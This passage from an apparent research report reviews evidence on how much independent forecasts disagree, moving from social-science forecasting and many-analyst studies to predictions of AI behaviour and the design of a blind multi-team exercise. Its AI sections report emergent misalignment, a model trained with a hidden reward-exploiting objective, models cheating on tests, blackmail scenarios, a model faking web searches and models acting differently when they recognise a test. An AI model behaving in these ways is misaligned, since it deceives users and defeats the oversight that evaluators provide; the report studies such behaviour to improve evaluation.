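A single artificial task that took forecasters about twenty minutes is a narrow basis for conclusions about expertise. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers more ground, with 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again informative but overestimated effect sizes. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people did forecast well across several studies, which suggests that an organiser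 should choose teams by their past accuracy, where a record exists, rather than by their standing.

These studies show how far apart truly blind predictions can be and how large the errors are. They can't show what spread to expect from HRA teams, who work for weeks with a written method. They also don't cover rare events, where forecasts can differ by factors of a hundred or more.

### Teams predicting social trends

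The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), led by Igor Grossmann, set teams a harder task in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In May 2020, it asked social scientists to predict twelve measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, month by month for the following year. Each of the 86 teams received the same 39 months of past data, chose which measures to predict and used any method it liked. In November 2020, 120 teams made new forecasts for the remaining six months using more recent data.

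The main results plot a line for each team but don't give the spread as a number. They give the error as a ratio, which is the forecast's average error divided by the average error that a forecast of "the same as last month" would have made in the past data. In the first tournament, the average ratio ranged from about 1 for the easiest measure to nearly 6 for the hardest. The pandemic partly explains the high ratios, because the denominator comes from calmer years.

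A fairer test compares the teams with simple rules applied to the same period. The organisers used the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. The scientists clearly beat all three rules on one of the twelve measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They did no better than 802 members of the public on eight measures in the first tournament.

Many teams made the same error. Their forecasts, like the public's, started near the last values before the pandemic, and for many measures they predicted too little change. As a result, the forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the last six, when several measures moved back towards their old levels. A reader who saw only that scientists and the public agreed on half of the measures might have taken that agreement as a sign that the forecasts were accurate.

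Teams were slightly more accurate if a member had published on the topic or if they had experience of forecasting tournaments, but each factor accounted for 1% or less of the variation in accuracy. Using the historical data mattered more, yet about half of the teams relied on theory or intuition alone. Among teams that used statistical models, those with simpler models were more accurate.

All of these forecasts concern one country in one very unusual year, so a single surprise could spoil every team's predictions. The tournament is good evidence that social scientists can be wrong at the same time, but weaker evidence of how accurately they would forecast an ordinary year.

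### Many teams analysing the same data

In the first many-analyst study, Silberzahn and colleagues asked analysts to use one dataset to test whether football referees are biased against players with darker skin. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) write in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* that the 29 analyses used 29 different statistical models and produced results ranging from modestly negative to strongly positive.

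Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues then gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had decided whether to accept gambles. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the teams answered nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether activity in a certain brain region was significantly related to a feature of the gambles. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the scans in the same way and that this affected their conclusions. Yes-or-no answers can show how the teams divided, but not how far apart their underlying estimates were.

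The brain-imaging project also used prediction markets, in which researchers trade contracts that pay out if a certain result occurs. Such markets have a moderately good record on the related question of whether a published finding will hold up when the study is repeated. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* pools four earlier projects, in which market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 76 of 104 findings (73%) and surveys of researchers did so for 68 of 103 (66%). The difference could be due to chance. Because traders see the current price, a market produces one combined forecast and can't show how widely independent forecasts would vary.

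To study why analysts disagree, Breznau and colleagues gave 161 researchers in 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team submitted its plan before running its analysis. Of these teams, 71 produced estimates, using 1,253 statistical models in total. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest could not be distinguished from zero. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

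The organisers then recorded 107 features shared by at least three teams, including choices about the sample, the measures and the type of model. In a regression, the identified choices explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

Each team's full set of choices must determine its estimate, even where the variation is unexplained, because anyone who runs the same code on the same data gets the same number. But many choices were unique to one or two teams, and the effect of one choice may depend on several others. With only 71 teams, a regression can't separate so many combinations. A client with a list of each team's main choices would therefore still not have known why two teams differed.

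### Objections to the many-analyst studies

The estimates in the immigration study differed little in size. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, point out that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. Nearly all teams therefore found an effect close to zero, and they disagreed mainly about whether it was statistically significant. In *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke agree that significance is a poor way to judge evidence. But they answer that researchers still use it, because a sizeable minority of the conclusions supported the hypothesis despite the small effects.

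Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the teams were answering different questions. They could choose among six survey items, on topics from pensions to housing, and among several measures of immigration, and they could compare countries with each other or over time. Engzell writes that it would be remarkable if the results did not vary. Much of the variation was also between models from the same team, and researchers routinely report such variation within a single paper.

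This objection is the most damaging for anyone who wants to use the study to measure disagreement between teams. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the variance between teams at 11.2% of the total. They consider this share substantial and note that the variation remained broad after they adjusted for the different measures. But almost nine tenths of the variance was within teams, so the headline figure of 95.2% mostly concerns differences among the models that each team ran. The recorded features still left 82.4% of the variance between teams unexplained.

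*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* leaves the immigration study out of its comparison of many-analyst studies because teams reported several results for the same hypothesis, and it is not clear which one to count. Only three social science studies met its requirements. An organiser of a blind prediction exercise can avoid this ambiguity by asking every team for one number per question.

Researchers still dispute whether the analysts' opinions influenced their results. Breznau and colleagues found no significant association. Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied the same teams again in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. Their earlier working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that teams in favour of immigration estimated more positive effects than teams opposed to it, and that peers gave lower marks to the methods of teams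 with strong views. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but found a coding error that had in effect removed 80 data points from four teams. All of these points went against the ideology hypothesis, and with the error corrected the effect was no longer statistically significant. Because the result depends on the coding of four teams, it is too weak to justify choosing analysts by their opinions.

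These studies measure disagreement after the data are in. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social policies, so the organisers could calculate the spread of the teams' estimates but not their error. The spread could be smaller than in a blind exercise, because the data constrain the answers, or larger, because each team partly defines its own question. It would therefore be a mistake to carry the figures over from one kind of exercise to the other.

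The studies are relevant to analysing the outcome of a prediction exercise. They strengthen the case for registering the analysis plan with the predictions, because otherwise the choice of analyst can decide which forecast looks best. The organisers could also have a second group repeat the analysis.

### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Since about 2024, researchers have also asked language models to predict how people will behave in experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 pre-registered survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes compared with no intervention or a different one. They had GPT-4 simulate many different Americans' answers to each version of a survey, then compared the answers between versions. The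 predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. *Nature* published the study in 2026, with Ashokkumar as first author and slightly different counts.

A correlation measures whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones. It would still be 0.85 if every prediction were twice as large, so a client can't use it to judge how far off a given prediction is. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states another objection in its title. Simulated answers can look just like real survey data and still get the treatment effect wrong, because that effect is the difference between two groups.

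Vivalt (2026) measured the size of the errors directly in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* The study covers 36 papers, nearly all on randomised experiments, whose results first appeared in 2026. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the researchers' registered plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model received the papers. Six models then forecast the effects without web access. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its reported knowledge cutoff, because a model that has read the result in training is not predicting blind.

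GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its average error was 0.098 standard deviations of the outcome, and half of its errors were below 0.053. Always guessing the average effect in the other papers gave an average error of 0.122, so the model's was about 20% lower. On squared errors, which give large misses more weight, the model's average was 39% lower. The comparison slightly favours the simple guess, because it uses the other papers' results, which nobody could have known in advance. Vivalt did not have economists answer the same questions, so the study does not show whether they would have done better.

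The models' uncertainty estimates were also well calibrated, unlike those of many human forecasters. Each model produced a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the effect in 75% to 83% of cases, and the effects with wider ranges were harder to predict. For the oldest model, GPT-5.1, the figure was 65%.

These results cover only the 1,459 questions that passed all the checks, out of 14,103 that the models drafted. Most of the drafted questions had no unique matching number in the papers. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when plans were longer, so a model might do worse with a vague description. Leakage of results is hard to rule out entirely, but the models still beat the simple guess when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had predicted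 best.

When Vivalt sent GPT-6 Astra the same requests again, its forecasts moved by only 0.011 standard deviations on average, about a ninth of its average error. Changing the prompt had very little effect on accuracy. Ten runs of one model would therefore look like ten teams in close agreement, but readers could infer almost nothing from that agreement about how wrong the forecasts were. Using models from different companies may help, but their similar accuracy in this study does not show whether they made the same mistakes.

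## The spread found in predictions about AI systems

The evidence on AI systems is newer and less complete than the evidence on control rooms. Researchers have compared many forecasts about AI with what happened, but most publish a group's average forecast or each forecaster's accuracy, not the spread of the forecasts. Their studies are therefore more useful for measuring error than disagreement, though a few allow a rough estimate of both.

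### Researchers and emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice, praised Nazis and asserted that AI should enslave humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the models misbehave much more widely.

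Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, the researchers surveyed others in the field to check whether they would have expected the results. The blogger thezvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, quotes a description of the survey by Owain Evans, one of the researchers. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans called it a little survey in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* treats the responses as a sign of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding.

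Hiding the real results among decoys was a good idea, because anyone asked about a single strange result will suspect that it happened. But the researchers rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities. One who thought a result had a 2% chance and one who thought it had a 25% chance could both have called it highly surprising. Evans's accounts also don't include how the ratings varied, so readers can't work out the spread of the predictions or the size of the error from them.

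The survey did settle an argument about whether the result was obvious. Several people wrote online that it was when the paper came out, and Evans could answer that researchers who hadn't seen it had not expected it. One commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it. According to thezvi, Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. That is correct, but it would have been equally correct if the models had changed in a different way, such as becoming rude.

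By 2026 emergent misalignment was well known in the field, but its occurrence was still hard to predict. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination, a forecaster, itself a language model, estimated the probability that the training would raise the failure rate by more than a set margin. Forecasters received a definition of the failure with ten sample test questions, 100 examples from the training data, a description of the model including its failure rate before training, and the rule for deciding the outcome.

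Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts using AUROC, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the seventeen leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. These scores reveal little about the spread, because two forecasters who both score 0.5 may have given the same probabilities or opposite ones.

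A more structured forecaster scored 0.80. It used four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure had emerged in earlier training runs
- how coherently the data pushed towards it
- how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour in general
- how often the model already failed before training

A formula fitted to past cases then turned the four numbers into a probability. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol combine the same numbers by judgement, it ranked the cases almost as well (0.79), but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared error, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. The failure emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, although nobody knew that rate in advance. An analyst can therefore put cases in roughly the right order and still give probabilities that are less accurate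 than a constant forecast.

These results come from multiple-choice tests of models trained on small datasets, usually of 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues describe the tests as a stand-in for behaviour in open conversation, where they found much weaker evidence that the forecasts were useful.

### Economists, AI experts and programmers

In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers and experts in economics and machine learning forecast the result.

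| Source | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, average forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, average forecast | −38% |
| Programmers, average forecast | −24% |
| Programmers, estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval: +2% to +39%) |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but it made the work take longer. Their average forecasts were within 15 percentage points of each other, but even the closest was off by 43 points, so groups with very different backgrounds clearly shared an error. The averages don't show how much individual forecasters differed.

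After doing the work, the programmers still believed that AI had made them faster. This estimate was not blind, but it was hardly more accurate than their forecast.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which they would have missed it most. The programmers' original forecast of 24% less time falls within the later interval for the returning group. Their 2025 error was therefore specific to the tools of that time, and an organiser can't assume that the next group of forecasters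 will be too optimistic by the same amount.

Forecasts of benchmark scores, which measure what AI can do rather than how it behaves, also contain shared errors. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right for a benchmark of hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%) and one of machine-learning research tasks (1.1 against 1.13), but it was 20 points too low for a set of cybersecurity tasks. It was also too low for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). The respondents made these underestimates even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone.

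The analysis focuses on medians but partly shows the spread for the research tasks. Some respondents predicted scores below 0.9, while others predicted scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score.

### Language models predicting machine-learning experiments

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether language models can tell in advance which ideas are worth the computing time, a choice AI agents must make when they run experiments on their own. Three models proposed changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. The models intended half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it. They then made the changes, which gave 269 usable results.

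Five models predicted the new score after each code change. Each model received the task, the existing program and its score, the idea, and the exact edits to the code. To pool the tasks, Bansal and colleagues expressed every score change in standard deviations of the real score changes on the same task. They then fitted a line that gives the predicted score change for each real one. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the real results explain. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

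| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope of the line | Average real change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, since every slope is below 1. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model had predicted about 1.2 on average and the worst about 0.5. This description is correct, but it does not by itself show that the models forecast badly. Even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would have a slope below 1, because some of what made the largest changes large was unforeseeable.

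Anyone using a prediction needs to know the average actual change for a given predicted change. The slope of actual change against predicted change is R² divided by the slope in the table. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.80, so an idea predicted to gain one standard deviation gained only 0.8 on average. It is also below 1 for the other four models. Users should therefore scale all these predictions down, even though the models "underestimate" large changes.

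The results give each model's accuracy but not how much the five predictions for the same idea differed. For the direction of the change, the accuracies at least limit how often two models can have disagreed. Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time and Kimi K3 69%, so they must have disagreed on between 13% and 49% of the ideas. The ranking of the models depended on the task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another, so its overall accuracy would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on either.

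The three strongest forecasting models were less accurate when they weren't shown the edits to the code, while the other two hardly changed. All eight competitions are public, so the models' training data may include descriptions of successful approaches. The models might do worse on a problem that nobody has written about.

Bansal and colleagues also had two models implement the same 66 ideas, to check whether the outcome depended on the implementer. For 58 of the ideas, the results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. In most of the other eight, either the idea was vague and left important choices open, so the two models in effect ran different experiments, or one model's run failed. A forecaster can't be expected to predict how someone will turn a vague description into an experiment.

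### Models predicting their own conduct

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares asking a model what it will do with several other ways of predicting its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured twelve models on nine tests of behaviour, including discrimination, lying under pressure and the misuse of tools. Three of the twelve were repeats of other models in the set, with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Each test covers many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

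The predictors estimated the rate for every condition. Some had only a description of the situation, while others had the exact test questions or the model's results under other conditions. The correlation in the table measures how well the predictions tracked which conditions had higher rates. A negative bias means the predicted rates were too low.

| Who or what the prediction is about | Information | Correlation | Average error (points) | Bias (points) |
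|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | Description | 0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | Description | 0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| The model, asked about itself | Its results under other conditions | 0.19 | – | – |
| The model, as judged by another model | Its results under other conditions | 0.28 | – | – |
| The model, asked about itself | Exact test questions | 0.24 | 23 | −9 |
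| The model, asked about AI agents in general | Exact test questions | 0.28 | 24 | −2 |
| Other models, each asked about itself (average) | Exact test questions | 0.35 | 22 | −8 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | No question asked | 0.53 | 18 | −1 |

Models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models asked about themselves give a general description of AI assistants in the first person and make it more flattering. The most accurate prediction in the table was the average of other models' actual behaviour.

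This average had a correlation of 0.89 for cheating to get a higher score, but −0.09 for breaking a company's policies while serving customers, where models differ more from each other. On a test of extreme situations in which an agent can blackmail or leak secrets, watching the model in newly written scenarios of the same kind predicted best (0.56). Across all nine tests, that expensive approach reached only 0.14.

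The study also contains the clearest example of predictions that agree but are wrong. When Blandfort and Pawar described the situations in PropensityBench and asked each of the twelve models how often it would pick the prohibited tool, all of them answered practically never in every condition. The measured rates were on average 42 percentage points higher. On the discrimination test the answers varied, but among the smaller models they correlated much more with each other (0.74 on average) than with the models' own behaviour (0.35).

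The wording of the question, however, could change a single model's prediction. Asked in general terms about cheating for a higher score, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75%. When the question specified that this meant choosing a wrong answer to gain points, the prediction fell to 0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%. The second wording gave more information about the test, but this didn't help across the tests where Blandfort and Pawar could make the comparison. Repeating the same wording produced very similar answers, as it did in Vivalt's study.

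Blandfort and Pawar also made blind predictions. They analysed one part of the data, then wrote down 13 expected outcomes for the rest before scoring it. Nine held, one held in part and three did not. They had expected, for instance, that the newly written scenarios would predict behaviour better if the model writing them could see the real test questions. This had raised the correlation by 0.22 in the first part of the data, but it made no difference in the second. Most of the 13 expectations were bounds with some slack, so the nine successes do not show that other forecasters could match this hit rate. The three failures are more informative, because the researchers already had results from the same models on the same tests.

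The tests are public, which may have made the models' task easier. Some models may also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would, and the study could not detect this.

### Forecasts by models from other developers

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) turns blind forecasting by language models into a fixed procedure. Schulz and Scheuber wanted to know how to interpret studies that describe AI models as anxious or depressed. In one of these studies, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, then lower after reading a relaxation exercise. The model may have been in a state that resembles anxiety, or it may just have continued the text in the way its training data made likely, since many published texts describe how people feel after a trauma.

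The procedure tests how predictable the result was. The organisers first decide how close a forecast must come to count as a match. At least two models from other developers then read the same text and predict the questionnaire score, once for a person and once for an AI model, under several wordings. The organisers report how much the predictions vary across wordings, and judge the match in light of that spread and the variation between repeated runs of the experiment. They exclude models from the tested model's own developer because these may share so much with it that neither a match nor a miss would be informative.

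Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. When asked about a person, all three correctly predicted the rise and the fall and the approximate size of each, but not the scores for the individual texts. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score fell more after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted. The article describes the matches in words and puts the individual predictions in a supplement, so its main text gives no figure for the spread.

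The three models agreed, and they were right about the two main effects. But this is only one experiment, and the study had already appeared when the models made their predictions. All three answered that they did not know the study, which makes it less likely that they were reciting it but doesn't rule out that they had read it.

The models' agreement means something different here than in ordinary forecasting, because Schulz and Scheuber want to know what the published literature would lead a reader to expect. It helps them that all the models have read the same literature. For someone who wants independent opinions, that overlap is a weakness, even when the models come from different companies.

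### Several evaluators examining the same model

People who independently investigate a finished model can also reach different conclusions, although they are not predicting a test result. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then independently investigated the model for worrying behaviour without knowing its objective.

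The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The difference in access plausibly explains the different outcome, but with only one team in that position, the study can't separate the effect of access from the team's skill or luck. Even so, anyone who commissions a single audit from outside a company could receive a report that misses a hidden objective, with nothing in it to show that other teams would have found it.

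Government institutes have also tested the same models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began its joint exercises in November 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and later moved on to other languages and to AI agents. The institutes wanted to find out how testing methods affect results and to agree on common methods. They compared measurements rather than predictions, so any differences show how precisely evaluators can establish the outcome, but not how much the institutes would have disagreed if they had predicted it beforehand.

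Evaluators can agree closely when they apply detailed written rules to fixed material. Schulz and Scheuber had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately classify 43 published studies using the same codebook, and the two models put 41 in the same class. They agreed less often where the codebook required them to weigh partial evidence. No human checked the classifications, so an error both models made would have gone unnoticed.

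### How this compares with the control rooms

Predictions measured so far for AI systems spread far less than the Halden predictions for the tube rupture, which covered a hundredfold range, mostly because people were asked to predict different kinds of quantities. The control-room teams could have given a probability of one in ten thousand or nine in ten. Forecasters of the METR trial predicted how long a task would take relative to the time without AI, and few people would expect a tenth or ten times as long. The average forecasts of the three groups correspond to 0.61, 0.62 and 0.76 of the time without AI, so the highest is only 1.25 times the lowest, although averages differ less than individual forecasts do. The measured value, 1.19, is almost twice the economists' forecast.

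When a quantity is small, a forecast can be off by a large ratio but only a few percentage points. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, respondents also predicted what percentage of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, a few people predicted more than 5%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. The median was therefore too high by a factor of three and the highest forecasts by at least a factor of eight, although these errors look fairly small in percentage points.

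Some disagreements about AI can't be expressed as a ratio because one of the predictions is zero. Gemini's two answers about cheating, 75% and 0%, are 75 points apart, but the ratio between them is undefined. The same problem arises in measuring the error of the unanimous 0% predictions for PropensityBench. If the models had answered 0.1%, they would have been off by a factor of more than 100, which is as bad as the worst predictions in the control-room study.

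In the closest equivalent to the Halden study, several teams would read the same information pack and each estimate the probability that an AI agent will take a particular forbidden action. None of the studies above did this, so anyone planning such an exercise for a rare action has no measured spread from AI to use. The predictions could differ by a factor of ten or more. The HRA teams differed by that much even with written methods and a precise definition of every failure, and forecasters of AI behaviour usually have neither.

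## Setting up the exercise: the question, the information and the blinding

An organiser who wants several teams to predict an AI agent's forbidden actions has no finished AI exercise to copy, but can draw on nuclear studies and some recent AI research that dealt with most of the practical problems. The organiser first has to decide who may know what. The NRC kept the Halden study's two-way blinding in its follow-up at an American plant's training simulator. An AI exercise can do the same by separating the organisers from the test staff. The organisers deal with the teams and see no results until they have summarised the predictions. The test staff run the agent, count what it does and see no predictions.

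### Defining the behaviour

In the cloud-budget job from the first section, the forbidden action is moving credits out of another team's budget without the required approval. Two people grading the transcripts may still disagree about which cases count. An agent may try the transfer and get an error message, ask for approval and go ahead before anyone answers, or make the transfer and reverse it a minute later. The organisers have to settle such cases in writing before the teams predict, because two teams with the same view of the agent will give different numbers if only one of them counts failed attempts. The organisers also have to say whether they are counting runs or actions, since an agent can make five forbidden transfers in one run.

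To check the definition, two graders can separately mark the same old transcripts, taken from another model so that nothing about the result leaks. For rare behaviour, the share of transcripts on which they agree is misleading. Suppose each grader flags 10 of 200 transcripts, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 190 of 200 (95%), even though each missed half of what the other flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

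κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two graders who each flagged 5% of transcripts at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. The organisers can then use the disputed transcripts to find cases the definition still has to cover.

At Halden, the organisers also decided which failures the teams would analyse. Dang, Bye and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of HRA Methods*, explain that the teams might otherwise have modelled the accident in different but equally valid ways, and the organisers would have struggled to match the crews' data to all of them. But this leaves out the search for possible failures, which is part of the job. Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) in the Context of HRA Validation/Benchmarking*,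 note that in ATHEANA this search is important for the probabilities that follow from it. An AI exercise can include the search and still have every team analyse the same failures by asking the teams what might go wrong, collecting their answers, and only then sending the definition of the failures to analyse.

The definition also determines how often the failure will occur. In the American study, the NRC made some failure criteria stricter than a normal plant risk model would, partly so that the staff could see clearly whether a crew had succeeded. Stricter criteria make the predictions easier to check, but the predicted event then differs slightly from the one a regulator cares about. Pairs of scenarios that differ in one condition, like the Halden relief-valve events, are more informative than scenarios so hard that most crews fail, because, as Forester and colleagues point out, most methods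 would predict a high failure rate in such hard scenarios anyway.

### Fixing the test

Before anyone predicts, the organisers have to fix the model version, the prompts, the tools and what they return, the sampling settings, the number of runs and the grader. If the grader is a language model, they also have to fix its version and instructions.

The model's tools are easy to neglect, and an information pack that describes them wrongly can mislead every team in the same direction. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT in 20 ways. They took real conversations with earlier models, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour with automatic graders. After the release, they used the same graders to count it in real conversations. The largest error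 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test set-up and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5.

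A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation.

The number of runs depends on the rarest behaviour that the exercise has to detect. If a behaviour's true rate is p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a rate of 1%. Williams and colleagues calculated that even about 700,000 replies would let them rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above roughly 3 in 100,000, and only if their audit caught every kind that occurred at least ten times.

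The rule for judging the predictions must also fit the test, as a failed prediction in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) shows. Groups of 32 agents, all running the same small language model, debated for eight rounds whether a claim was true. Fukushima used tests of single agents to predict that groups would stop settling on the wrong answer once each agent read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. The prediction would count as correct if, among groups where at most a quarter of the agents had started out right, the share ending up wrong fell below 20% near that point. That share never fell below 75% in the range tested.

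The prediction failed mainly because Fukushima had measured the single agents on other claims, whose wording made the right answer easier to reach. The criterion was also poor, because the theory describes where a group ends up after unlimited time and the test lasted eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds using the original assumptions, 67% of the groups near the predicted point still ended up wrong, so the prediction would have failed there even if its assumptions had been right. A team can catch this flaw before the freeze by simulating results from its own prediction and applying the judging rule to them.

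The organisers should state that analysts are predicting the model's behaviour in the test rather than in real use, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Two teams that agree about the model may therefore give different numbers if one predicts its real-world behaviour and the other predicts the test result.

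### The information pack and access to the model

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the Halden information pack consists of the full prompts, the tools with examples of what they return, the rules the agent is supposed to follow, the model's published test results and the definition of the behaviour.

If the information pack has little detail, each team fills the gaps with its own assumptions, and part of the spread comes from teams imagining different tests. According to Forester and colleagues, critics of one early HRA benchmark complained that the teams had used different assumptions, perhaps because of how the organisers had designed the study. A detailed pack removes this source of disagreement but can contain hints. The Halden organisers had no complete English translation of the procedures, so they sent only those they expected the crews to use, which gave the teams a hint about how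 the organisers thought the accident would go. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the missing procedures might also have influenced the crews.

Organisers can also let each team ask for what it needs. Knowing what to ask is part of an analyst's skill, so giving everyone the same information may produce more agreement than clients would find in practice. Forester and colleagues chose equal information for the first study and suggested that later ones let each method use only the information its users request. Sharing every question and answer, as at Halden, keeps assumptions consistent. But teams can learn what another team is worried about from a question such as "Does the agent see the policy again after an error?", so organisers should reword questions neutrally before passing them on.

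Access to the model is a similar choice. In the American nuclear study, the teams visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed the trainers. The NRC thinks this may have improved the predictions, but teams also ran the interviews differently and drew different conclusions from them. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is to let teams try the model on unrelated jobs, with the same budget for everyone and a log of every request. How much access is safe depends on the pack:

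| | No access to the model | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the test | Teams rely on what they know about similar models | Teams also learn from their own experiments |
| Full description | Teams judge a specific situation | Teams could rebuild the test and run it |

In the last case, the log is the only protection against a team that measures the result and submits it as a forecast. For a first exercise, giving analysts a full description but no access to the model is the easiest choice to defend. It may understate how well analysts could predict in practice, because most of them can try the model first.

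### Chan's prediction evaluations

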